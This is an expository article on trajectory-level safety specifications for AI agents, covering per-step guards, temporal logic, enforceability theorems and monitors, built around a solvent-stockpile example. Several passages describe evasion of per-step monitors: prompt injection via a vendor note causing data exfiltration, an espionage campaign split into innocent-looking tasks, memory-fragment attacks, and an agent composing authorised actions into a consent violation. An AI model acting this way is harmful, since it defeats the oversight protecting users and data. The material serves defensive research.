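# Trajectory-level safety specifications: temporal logic, shields and barrier functions

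## Why checking each action misses what the actions add up to

A trajectory-level safety specification is a rule about everything a system does over a period of time, precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers routinely use such rules to design automatic controllers that keep a drone inside a safe region or a robot clear of obstacles. Researchers now also write them for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email account, a file system or a purchasing system. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the dominant safeguard for agents is a guard that inspects each tool call in isolation, and people treat a sequence as approved if each step was approved.

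Suppose an agent keeps a laboratory stocked with a restricted solvent. The laboratory permits any single order of up to 10 litres and prohibits holding more than 100 litres. The store starts empty, nobody uses any solvent, and the agent places eleven orders of 10 litres each. Every order complies with the order limit, but after the eleventh delivery the store holds 110 litres, 10 litres over the storage limit.

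The eleventh 10-litre order is identical to the first, but it breaks the limit because the store already holds 100 litres, which the order form doesn't show. Lowering the cap on each order only delays the violation. With a cap of 5 litres, the store can exceed 100 litres on the twenty-first order, and with any cap *c* above zero, it can do so once the number of orders exceeds 100/*c*. A cap does work if something else limits the number of orders, since ten orders of at most 10 litres can't exceed 100 litres in total. But enforcing that limit means counting the orders, which requires a record of past actions.

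A list of the check's approvals cannot replace that record. Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, argues that no way of combining the pass-or-fail verdicts alone can determine whether a sequence did harm, because the harm can depend on what the actions were and when they happened. In the solvent example, eleven orders of 1 litre and eleven orders of 10 litres both get eleven approvals, but the stores end up with 11 litres in the first case and 110 in the second.

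United States rules on chemicals used to make illegal drugs address this by limiting totals. Under the sales restrictions in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a shop may sell one purchaser at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine base in a calendar day, "without regard to the number of transactions". A mobile vendor may also sell one purchaser no more than 7.5 grams in any 30 days. Two sales of the full daily amount total 7.2 grams, so a third within 30 days breaks the longer limit even though each sale stays within the daily one. The eCFR also requires a business with several locations to devise a system for detecting buyers who spread their purchases across them to stay under a cumulative threshold.

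### Totals, sequences and drift

Some harms depend on when actions happen rather than on quantity. Suppose the agent may switch off the solvent store's leak alarm for testing and may also admit a delivery driver to unload drums. Unloading before the test is fine, but unloading while the alarm is off is dangerous because nobody will notice a leaking drum, and a single litre is enough to break the rule.

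Data leaks often result from actions that are each safe on their own. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a simple example. Reading an internal document is safe and sending an email is safe, but reading a document that contains credentials and then sending an email can be a leak. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in the request are all acceptable.

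Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is evident from the proposed call and its arguments, and cumulative if recognising it requires relating the call to earlier events. Their monitor caught 86.2% of the cumulative violations in their benchmark when it kept a running record of which files derive from which, but only 20.0% without that record. Human reviewers have the same difficulty. In a study with 80 volunteers, those who saw a conventional approval prompt let through 55.0% of the violating actions. Adding the exact arguments of the call reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original policy and a full log of events reduced it further, but only to 32.5%.

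Slow drift is harder to notice because each step can look normal even when compared with the previous one. Suppose the laboratory normally aims to keep 40 litres in store and lets the agent adjust that target by up to 5% a month. A check that compares each new target with last month's passes a 5% increase every month, and after twelve of them the target is 40 × 1.05¹², or about 72 litres. That is within the 100-litre limit but about 80% above the original target. A check that compares each target with the original 40 litres and allows a rise of up to 25% refuses the fifth increase, which would take the target to about 51 litres. The two checks differ in their *baseline*, the reference value from which they measure change.

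Stewart gives a similar calculation for a three-stage hiring process. At each stage, the selection rate of a protected group is 80% of the majority's, which just meets an 80% standard. Over the whole process, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Whenever two or more stages each just meet a threshold below 1, the overall ratio falls below that threshold. Stewart accepts that checks on single actions may be enough for some systems, such as a spam filter that judges each email independently and keeps no memory.

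How often agents fail this way on their own depends a lot on the model. Pandey and colleagues ran a live agent with an open-weights model, and in 22 of 60 runs it broke a user-consent rule by combining actions that were each authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they audited offline, resisted every class of failure they tried. They point out that this safety came from the model's behaviour, not from a monitor.

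People can also split a task deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group had used its coding tool to target roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company judged with high confidence that the group was Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers broke the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks, which the model carried out without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites the case, under the group's label GTG-1002, as an example of safety properties that hold for single agents but fail for a group of agents. Attackers can also spread the pieces over time. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) studies attacks that leave fragments in an agent's persistent memory over several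 runs, while the monitor starts each run with no safety record of its own.

### States, actions and traces

A *state* describes the world at one moment, in as much detail as the rule needs. For the stockpile, the state is the number of litres in store, *s*. An *action* is something the agent does that can change the state. If we ignore delivery times, an order of *q* litres changes *s* to *s* + *q*. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions over time: 0 litres, order 10, 10 litres, order 10, 20 litres, and so on up to 110 litres. A *trace* is the part of the trajectory that a check can observe, recorded as a sequence of events. For a check inside the purchasing software, the trace is eleven orders. It would not include a drum that a colleague carried in by hand, even though the drum would change the trajectory.

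A *per-step check* permits or refuses each proposed action before it takes effect. Pandey and colleagues model it as a condition on the current state and the proposed action, so what it can enforce depends on what the state contains. A check given only *q* can enforce *q* ≤ 10 but cannot limit the store. The rule that matters here is *s* ≤ 100, which is an *invariant*, a condition on the state that must hold at every moment.

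A *finite automaton* is the natural way to check rules about order. It is an abstract machine with a fixed, finite set of states that reads events one at a time and moves between states according to a table. The alarm rule needs two states, ON and OFF, and the automaton starts in ON. In ON, a delivery leaves the state unchanged, and "alarm switched off" moves the automaton to OFF. In OFF, "alarm switched on" moves it back to ON, but the table has no move for a delivery, so the automaton rejects the trace if one occurs. It therefore accepts the sequence *delivery, alarm off, alarm on, delivery* but rejects *alarm off, delivery* at the second event.

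The idea is much older than language-model agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider drew a two-state automaton for the rule that a program may never send a message once it has read a file, which is nearly the example in *SafetyDrift*. This rule is stricter than most users would want. Schneider acknowledges that a mechanism that enforces a stronger policy also enforces the weaker one, but may forbid harmless behaviour too, and in the extreme case forbids everything.

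An automaton can also keep a running total. If every order is for exactly 10 litres, eleven states are enough, one for each total from 0 to 100 litres in steps of ten. The 100-litre state has no transition for another order.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The demand for both a mathematical rule and a demonstration that a system will obey it took its present form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. For systems whose failures would be serious, they therefore ask for a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They do not claim that this architecture is new, and they trace it back to a problem-solving program from 1961.

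The *world model* is a mathematical description of how actions and outside events change the world. It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation, rather than a single distribution, because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities. In the laboratory, the model must represent that an order of *q* litres adds *q* litres, that staff may use some solvent or none, and that colleagues may bring in their own drums if they are able to. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to include too many possibilities rather than too few. They observe that without such a model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. For example, one could check an order for 10 litres but not the resulting total of 110 litres in the store.

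The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which trajectories are acceptable. Formally, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy, where a policy is the rule that maps the agent's past observations and actions to its next action. For the solvent, it is enough to assign 1 if the store stays at or below 100 litres in every trajectory the model allows, and 0 otherwise. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" loosely, for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. In formal methods, *safety property* has a narrower meaning. It is a rule whose every violation shows within some finite initial part of the trajectory, and nothing later can repair the violation. The 100-litre limit is a safety requirement in both senses.

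The *verifier* supplies evidence, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Here the proof is by induction. It assumes that solvent comes in only through orders, and that a check refuses any order from the agent for which *s* + *q* would exceed 100. The store starts at 0 litres. If it holds at most 100 litres before an order, the check ensures that it holds at most 100 afterwards, and using solvent only lowers the level, so the level never exceeds 100. The check allows the agent's first ten orders and refuses the eleventh. The proof does not depend on the agent's goals or reasoning.

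Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, build a system of this kind for tool calls. Before a call can run, the agent must supply a proof that the call preserves the agreed constraints in every case the tool models allow, and a small trusted program checks the proof. In one example, the agent has a travel budget of 2,000 euros, including fees, with no limit on individual payments. After a 900-euro hotel booking, it may spend the remaining 1,100 euros in any amounts and order, as long as it proves each time that the total stays within the budget. The researchers prove that the constraints hold even for a hostile agent, but the parties still have to trust the descriptions of what the tools do.

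That dependence also draws the strongest criticism of the framework, which is that the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This answer is convincing for a rule about litres of solvent in a store, but less convincing for a rule such as "never give harmful advice", which they concede would need a very detailed model of the world to formalise robustly. On their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 to 7, the solvent rule would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.

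The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this work through a programme that Dalrymple directed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire many of the needed skills anyway. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), keeps the mathematical approach. It would express specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens, and it lists barrier functions, which certify that a system never leaves a safe region, as a possible form of evidence. However, Ammann considers timely international consensus on running powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper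 less likely than it once seemed.

The solvent proof was easy because the rule limited the amount in stock, which can be measured at each step. If the rule instead limited purchases to 100 litres a year, the stock level would not be enough. A laboratory that has bought 90 litres and used 80 has 10 in stock, and so does one that has bought 10 and used none. Two more orders of 10 litres would put only the first over the limit, but a check that looks only at stock can't tell the two laboratories apart. The state must also include the year's purchases so far. The alarm rule and the drifting target would need a different running quantity. The general problem is to find what to add to the state so that a check on one step can enforce a rule about all of them.

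## Which rules about whole trajectories can be enforced step by step

A check can enforce a limit on stock or on a year's purchases if the state includes the right running total, but for some rules no record of the past is enough. Suppose the laboratory requires the agent to enter every order in a chemicals register eventually, with no deadline. However long an order has gone unregistered, the agent has not broken the rule, because it may still make the entry later. A check that permits or refuses one action at a time therefore never has a violation to refuse.

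### Safety and liveness

The storage limit is a safety property and the register rule is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined both kinds of property in *Defining Liveness*. They represent a rule as the set *P* of infinite sequences of states it accepts, and treat a run that ends as repeating its last state forever.

A rule *P* is a *safety property* if every sequence outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside *P* for every continuation β. A rule *P* is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning α has a continuation β such that αβ is in *P*. The register rule is a liveness property because, however many entries are missing, the agent can still make them all.

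Many rules combine safety and liveness. "The agent orders nothing until the safety officer has inspected the store, and the inspection does eventually happen" contains a safety property, which forbids early orders, and a liveness property, which requires an inspection. Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule can be split this way. The safety part accepts every sequence that never reaches a point after which the rule can't be satisfied. The liveness part excludes only sequences that never reach such a point but still break the rule, such as one in which everybody waits forever for the inspection.

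Adding a deadline makes the register rule a safety property. If the agent must register each order within seven days, a violation is visible as soon as the seventh day ends without an entry, and a later entry does not undo it.

### What counts as enforcing a rule

A check that refuses every order keeps the store below 100 litres, but it also refuses orders that would not have broken the limit. Researchers therefore usually want a check to be both *sound*, meaning that every run it lets through satisfies the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves alone every run that would have satisfied the rule anyway. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) count a rule as enforced only if the monitor is both.

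Without transparency, the requirement that a monitor leave acceptable runs unchanged, the question of what it can enforce becomes trivial. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) shows that a monitor that may delete any action, even in acceptable runs, can enforce every rule that permits doing nothing, because it can delete every action.

Real guards on AI agents can come close to this. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an agent through 949 episodes with a small language model judging each tool call. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the guard blocked 78% of calls, and the task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

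### Schneider's argument

In his 2000 paper, Schneider considered a monitor that observes a program's steps and can respond only by terminating the program just before it breaks the rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A monitor that enforces a rule step by step observes only one run, not what the program would have done in others, so the rule must be a condition that each run meets or fails on its own.

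The monitor also has no information about the future. A run may have broken the rule so far when later steps could still repair the violation, as when the agent has placed an order but not yet registered it. The agent might stop before registering it, so a sound monitor has to prevent the order. But this also prevents the run in which the agent registers the order later, so the monitor isn't transparent. Only rules whose violations can't be repaired avoid this problem.

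Finally, the monitor has to act at some particular step. If a run could break the rule without any finite prefix breaking it, the monitor would never terminate that run. So the monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs within finitely many steps and no later steps can repair it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties.

The laboratory can therefore combine these monitors, using one for the storage limit and another for the leak alarm. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so any run that both monitors allow satisfies both rules.

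### Monitors that hold back and add actions

Ligatti and colleagues studied a monitor that can do more than terminate the program. Their *edit automaton* can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions of its own. This lets it hold actions back until the sequence becomes acceptable and then release them. When the agent places an order, the monitor queues it until the agent writes the register entry, then sends out both together. If the agent never writes the entry, the monitor never sends the order.

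This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal properties*. Under such a rule, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, but it includes the register rule only if the agent deals with one order at a time. Suppose the agent always places the next order before it registers the previous one: *order 1, order 2, entry 1, order 3, entry 2*, and so on. Every order eventually gets its entry, but after the first order at least one is always outstanding, so a monitor that must preserve the sequence of actions can never safely release the queue.

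The queue also has to be invisible to the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. If the register entry needs the supplier's confirmation number, the monitor can't hold back the order, because the supplier won't confirm an order it hasn't received.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows how much of the extra power comes from delay. It considers finite runs and requires the monitor to pass on each action of an acceptable run as it occurs. Under this requirement, if the program can produce any sequence of actions, suppression and insertion add nothing, and the monitor can again enforce only safety properties. The monitor can enforce more properties if an analysis of the program has ruled out some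 sequences in advance. For example, if engineers have arranged for every run to end with an explicit "stop" event, the monitor can wait for that event and insert any missing register entries before it. This relaxes Schneider's assumption that the monitor has no information about the future. A drawback of editing monitors is that they are harder to combine, since one may insert an action that another forbids.

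AI agents mostly fall back into Schneider's case, because many of their tool calls are irreversible. Ray models a gate that must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect. He proves that it can enforce only those safety properties for which the gate's automaton can recognise every acceptable finite beginning. The option to replace calls does not let it enforce any more properties. Such a gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't retract a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have followed.

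The gate can enforce a cap on transfers, though, by keeping a running total for each recipient and day, much as the solvent check does for the store. Ray's theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to the questions in its rule, which is reasonable for a sum of money. But to decide whether an email contains personal data, the gate depends on a judge that makes mistakes, so Ray can offer only statistical guarantees.

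### Events that a check cannot refuse

A monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gave the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. The monitor cannot enforce this rule because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce a limit counted in program steps, since halting the program also stops the count.

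*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a theory around this observation. It divides events into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which the monitor can merely record. The paper represents time by a "tick" event that occurs once per time unit and is only observable. Two of its policies look similar, but a monitor can enforce only one of them.

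The login policy forbids any login for 3 time units after a failure. Failures and ticks are only observable, so the monitor can't control them, but logins are controllable, so it can refuse them. After a failure, the monitor refuses every login until it has counted four ticks. It needs four because a failure may come just before a tick, in which case three ticks cover little more than two time units. The monitor can enforce this policy because a run can break it only at a login.

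The delivery policy requires a delivery within 3 time units of each request. After the sequence *request, tick, tick, tick*, the policy still holds, because the delivery could come now. A fourth tick would break it, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick. The monitor could have refused the request, but then it would also have blocked every request that would have been followed by a delivery on time. So no monitor of this kind can enforce the policy, even though the policy is a safety property.

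Basin and colleagues turn this into an exact test. A monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every violating run has a finite beginning that does not end in an only-observable event and that has no acceptable continuation.
- An algorithm can decide whether a given finite sequence still has an acceptable continuation.
- The rule accepts the empty run, in which nothing has happened yet.

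Here, "continuation" means only a sequence that can actually occur. The engineers specify in advance which sequences can occur, for instance by stating that time never stops, so the result depends on a simple world model.

The seven-day deadline for register entries fails the test in the same way as the delivery policy, since a violation occurs when a day ends. But the laboratory could let the monitor write the missing entry. Khoury and Hallé allow for this by sorting actions into four kinds: those a monitor can suppress, those it can insert, those it can both suppress and insert, and those it can only observe. They prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never shrinks the set of rules it can enforce. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses a similar scheme for the European Union's privacy regulation. It labels each event as observable, "causable" or "suppressable",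 and what an enforcer can guarantee depends on these labels.

### Limits on purchases and limits on stock

A cap on total purchases passes the test because the total rises only when the agent places an order, and the check can refuse orders. A limit on purchases over the past 365 days also passes, because the passage of time can only remove old purchases from that total and so never causes a violation.

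A cap on stock is harder to enforce if the stock can also grow without the agent. Suppose the cap is 100 litres, nobody uses any solvent, and a recycling unit returns 1 litre to the store each day, which a sensor reports to the check. The agent's orders fill the store to exactly 100 litres, and the check refuses any more. The next day the recycled litre arrives, and the store exceeds the cap at 101 litres. The check's information and arithmetic were correct, but it could only observe the recycled litre, not block it.

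Once the margin is gone, refusing orders no longer helps. If the store holds 95 litres when the check starts refusing every order, the store still reaches 100 litres after five days and 101 after six. Refusing sooner keeps the store within the limit only if it leaves room for all the solvent still to come, and the check needs a model of those arrivals to calculate how much room to leave. In this example no amount of room is enough, because even an empty store would exceed the limit on day 101.

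The laboratory can also change what the check controls. A valve on the recycling unit would make the daily litre controllable, and authority to order a waste collection would let the check lower the level. In Khoury and Hallé's terms, the valve would let the check suppress an action, and the authority to order a collection would let it insert one.

### Testing a rule before using it

For a rule written as a deterministic finite automaton, in which each event leads to at most one next state, the test is easy. Engineers look for a reachable state from which an only-observable event leads to rejection. The automaton for the delivery policy counts ticks after a request, and its last counting state has no transition for another tick. An automaton for the storage limit in whole litres has 101 states, from 0 to 100, and the 100-litre state has no transition for the recycled litre.

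Basin and colleagues also showed that the test is PSPACE-complete for *regular languages*, the sets of sequences that finite automata can recognise. A computer can always find the answer using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. The difficulty comes from automata that allow several next states for the same event. The test is also PSPACE-complete for rules in ordinary temporal logic. It becomes harder still, EXPSPACE-complete, when formulas include explicit time bounds, because a bound of 1,000 ticks takes four digits to write but may need a thousand states to count.

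For *context-free languages*, which can be recognized by an automaton with a stack (a last-in, first-out memory), the test is undecidable, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every rule. People can still settle individual cases by hand. One example is a rule that after any failure the program must undo all its actions in reverse order before it continues. Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent every event, but not if it can only observe failures, because another failure may occur while the program is undoing its actions.

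Engineers run the test once, when they write the rule, so a slow answer may be acceptable. While the agent is working, the check only has to follow the automaton from one state to the next. For simple limits on totals, the worst-case results should rarely matter, although it helps to keep the rules simple. Ray studied the related question of whether a rule can ever be violated, which is a basic check for badly written rules. The question is undecidable for rules that can increase, decrease and test for zero two unbounded counters. It is in PSPACE for a class of rules whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers, which includes caps on purchases.

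### Rules that compare several runs

Schneider assumes that a monitor judges one run at a time, which excludes some important rules. Suppose the laboratory doesn't want its supplier to learn whether a confidential project is under way. The project is under way, and the agent orders 10 litres. The order reveals the project if the agent would have ordered only 4 litres without it, but reveals nothing if the agent would have ordered 10 either way. The trace is the same in both cases, so no check can tell them apart from the trace alone.

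*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such rules their name. An ordinary rule is a set of acceptable runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce. The paper's main example is *noninterference*, which requires that removing the commands of users with high security clearance not change what users with low clearance observe.

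Some limits on averages are also hyperproperties. One example is a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be below 1 second, since a slow run may be acceptable if enough of the others are fast. A limit on the mean within each run, by contrast, is a rule about single runs.

Refusing actions can break a hyperproperty that previously held. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing runs until the system always outputs the secret bit violates the policy. The solvent check could also leak information. If the confidential project's purchases count towards the storage limit, a colleague whose 10-litre order is refused learns that the store already holds more than 90 litres.

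*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys languages for stating such rules and methods for verifying and monitoring them. With an ordinary per-step check, the usual workaround is to enforce a stricter rule about single runs that implies the intended rule. Schneider's ban on sending any message after reading a file is one example. The laboratory could likewise have the agent order exactly 10 litres every Monday, whether or not the project is running. A check that can only refuse actions would block any other order, but a missing Monday order could also reveal something about the project, so the check would need the power to place that order itself.

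## Writing cumulative limits in temporal logic

English rules can be ambiguous, and automata such as the 101-state one for the storage limit are exact but tedious to write. Engineers therefore usually write such rules in a *temporal logic*, which adds a few operators about time to "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Software then turns the formula into an automaton or another kind of monitor.

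### Linear temporal logic

The standard language of this kind is *linear temporal logic* (LTL). Its smallest parts are *atomic propositions*, statements that are true or false at each step, such as `order` ("the agent places an order") or `over` ("the store holds more than 100 litres"). Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, start from two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U), and derive eventually (F) and always (G) from them. Each appears in one of these solvent rules:

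- `G ¬over`: at every step, the store does not hold more than 100 litres.
- `F inspect`: now or later, the safety officer inspects the store.
- `G(off → X on)`: whenever someone switches the leak alarm off, the very next event switches it back on.
- `¬order U approve`: the agent places no order until someone approves, and someone does eventually approve.

The second half of the last rule is a liveness requirement, so a check that can only refuse actions cannot enforce it. The *weak until* operator, W, drops that half, so `¬order W approve` also holds if nobody ever approves and the agent never orders.

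Operators can be nested. `G(order → F entry)` is the register rule: whenever the agent orders, a register entry follows at some point.

These operators describe the future, but many rules are easier to state in terms of the past. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) uses three past-time operators: yesterday (Y), for the previous step; previously (P), for some point in the past; and since (S). `G(off → Y inspect)` means that someone may switch the alarm off only in the step right after an inspection. The alarm rule becomes `G(delivery → ¬(¬on S off))`, which means that no delivery may arrive if someone has switched the alarm off and nobody has switched it on since. Past-time formulas suit a per-step check because the trace so far determines whether they hold.

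LTL was originally defined for runs that never end, but an agent's task usually ends. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses the finite-trace version, LTLf, which has the same operators. At the last step, `X on` is false because no next step exists, so `G(off → X on)` forbids the agent to finish with the alarm off. A *weak next* operator, Xw, is true at the last step, so `G(off → Xw on)` would allow it. Other formulas change meaning more. For example, `G F inspect` requires infinitely many inspections on an endless run, but on a finite trace it requires only that the last step be an inspection.

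### Deadlines and quantities

*Metric temporal logic* attaches time intervals to the operators. `G(order → F[0,7] entry)` means that a register entry follows every order within seven days.

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) also has time intervals, but it replaces true-or-false propositions with thresholds on measured quantities. If *s* is the stock in litres, the storage limit is `G(100 − s ≥ 0)`. Besides a truth value, a formula then has a *robustness* value, which measures by how much the formula holds or fails. According to *RTAMT* (2025), which describes a software library for monitoring such formulas, Fainekos and Pappas first proposed this kind of measure for temporal logic.

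The calculation follows the structure of the formula. The robustness of a threshold is its margin, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. If the store holds 40, 70 and then 95 litres, the margins below 100 are 60, 30 and 5, so the storage limit holds with robustness 5. If the stock then reaches 110, the robustness falls to −10. Control barrier functions, discussed later, use a similar margin to restrict each action.

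At exactly 100 litres, the limit holds and its negation does not, yet both have robustness 0, so *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* that the minimum also cannot distinguish an isolated glitch from repeated violations. One day at 110 litres and a whole month at 110 litres both have robustness −10.

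### What plain formulas can count

LTL without arithmetic can count up to a fixed number by nesting temporal operators. The formula `¬F(order ∧ X F(order ∧ X F order))` allows at most two orders, because it rules out an order followed by a second and then a third. If every order is for 10 litres, a cap of 100 litres on total purchases allows ten orders, and the formula needs eleven nested copies of `order`.

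The formulas soon become impractically long. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2012), in *Counting CTL*, studied a related logic about the tree of all possible runs. They showed that a limit of *n*, which takes only a few digits to write with a counting operator, can require a plain formula with operators nested at least *n* deep. *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting* (2015) reports a similar result for LTL, where counting up to a fixed threshold adds no expressive power but makes formulas exponentially shorter.

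No LTL formula, however long, can compare two unbounded counts. Suppose the laboratory has a backlog of old drums and must dispose of one for each new drum it buys, so that disposals never fall behind purchases. After 30 disposals in a row, the agent may buy 30 drums. Every LTL formula can be translated into a finite automaton, so suppose an automaton with *n* states enforces this rule. There are *n* + 1 possible counts from 0 to *n* disposals, so the automaton must be in the same state after two different counts, a smaller one *i* and a larger one *j*. The rule allows *j* purchases after *j* disposals but not after *i*. The automaton gives the same verdict in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

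Laroussinie and colleagues use the same kind of argument for the rule that a system never receives more messages than were sent. The obstacle disappears if the difference is bounded. For example, if disposals can never run more than 50 drums ahead, 51 states are enough.

### Adding arithmetic

The usual remedy is to let formulas compare numbers directly. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) replaces propositions with statements from a mathematical theory such as integer arithmetic. If *d* and *p* are the numbers of drums disposed of and purchased so far, the drum rule is `G(d ≥ p)`.

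One way to keep the totals is to define them in the formula. Winkler and colleagues write *p′* for the value of *p* at the next step. If *p* is the number of litres purchased so far and *q* is the size of the current order, `G(p′ = p + q′)` makes *p* a running total. However, Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* that once formulas can compare values at different steps, no algorithm can always determine whether a rule can still be satisfied. The problem is decidable if each comparison uses values from a single step.

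The other option is to keep the total outside the formula. Laroussinie and colleagues suggested adding counters to the model and using propositions such as "the counter is at most 100". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) does this for the tool calls of language-model agents.

A limit over a rolling window requires a sum over recent events. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes MonPoly, a monitoring tool whose logic includes sums, averages, minima and maxima. In the paper's example, a bank customer may have at most five withdrawal peaks in the last 31 days, where a peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the customer's average over that period.

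Some limits apply to total time instead of total amount. Chen and colleagues discuss an electrical standard that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. They state that plain STL cannot express such limits, and they add an operator that sums the time for which a condition holds. For a fixed window in discrete time, plain STL can express them, but the formula can be very long. A formula could limit the store to exceeding 80 litres on at most 10 days in any 30 by ruling out every set of eleven such days, but a 30-day window contains more than 54 million sets of eleven days.

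### Four specifications in full

In the table, *s* is the stock in litres, *q* is the amount ordered on a given day and *g* is the target stock level. `SUM[0,29] q` is shorthand for the total ordered today and over the previous 29 days.

| Rule | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on holdings | `G(s ≤ 100)` | At every step, the store holds at most 100 litres. |
| Cap on purchases in any 30 days | `G(SUM[0,29] q ≤ 60)` | On every day, the orders of the last 30 days total at most 60 litres. |
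| Approval before the first order | `G(order → P approve)` | Whenever the agent orders, someone has already approved. |
| Bound on distance from a starting value | `↓g₀. G(g₀ − 10 ≤ g ≤ g₀ + 10)` | Store the target's present value as *g₀*. From now on, the target stays within 10 litres of it. |

The purchase cap has the same form as the 30-day limit on mobile sales of pseudoephedrine. It covers every 30-day window because the formula applies on the day each window ends. A cap per calendar month is weaker because it would allow 60 litres on 31 January and another 60 on 1 February.

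Under the approval rule, one approval covers all later orders. To make approvals lapse after a week, the laboratory would write `P[0,7] approve`. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of language-model agents, has a similar rule that lets an agent send outreach messages only if it has queried a database within the last 3,600 seconds.

The arrow in the last formula is a *freeze quantifier*, which stores a value for later comparison. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) uses it to record which customer made a large transaction, so that a monitor can look for further transactions by the same customer over the next three days. The quantifier's position determines when the value is stored. `↓g₀. G(…)` stores the target once, at the start, while `G(↓x. Xw(g ≤ 1.05x))` stores it again at every step and compares it only with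 the next value. With monthly steps, the second formula therefore accepts the whole year of 5% increases from the drift example.

### From a formula to a monitor

One way to monitor a formula is *progression*, which rewrites it after each event into the requirement on the rest of the trace. If `entry` occurs now, `F entry` becomes `true`; otherwise it stays as it is. `G a` becomes whatever `a` still requires, together with `G a`. `¬order W approve` becomes `true` on an approval and `false` on an order, and any other event leaves it unchanged.

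Suppose the agent must get approval before its first order and must eventually register its orders. The starting formula is `(¬order W approve) ∧ G(order → F entry)`.

| Event | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `approve` | `G(order → F entry)` | Currently true |
| `order` | `F entry ∧ G(order → F entry)` | Currently false |
| `entry` | `G(order → F entry)` | Currently true |

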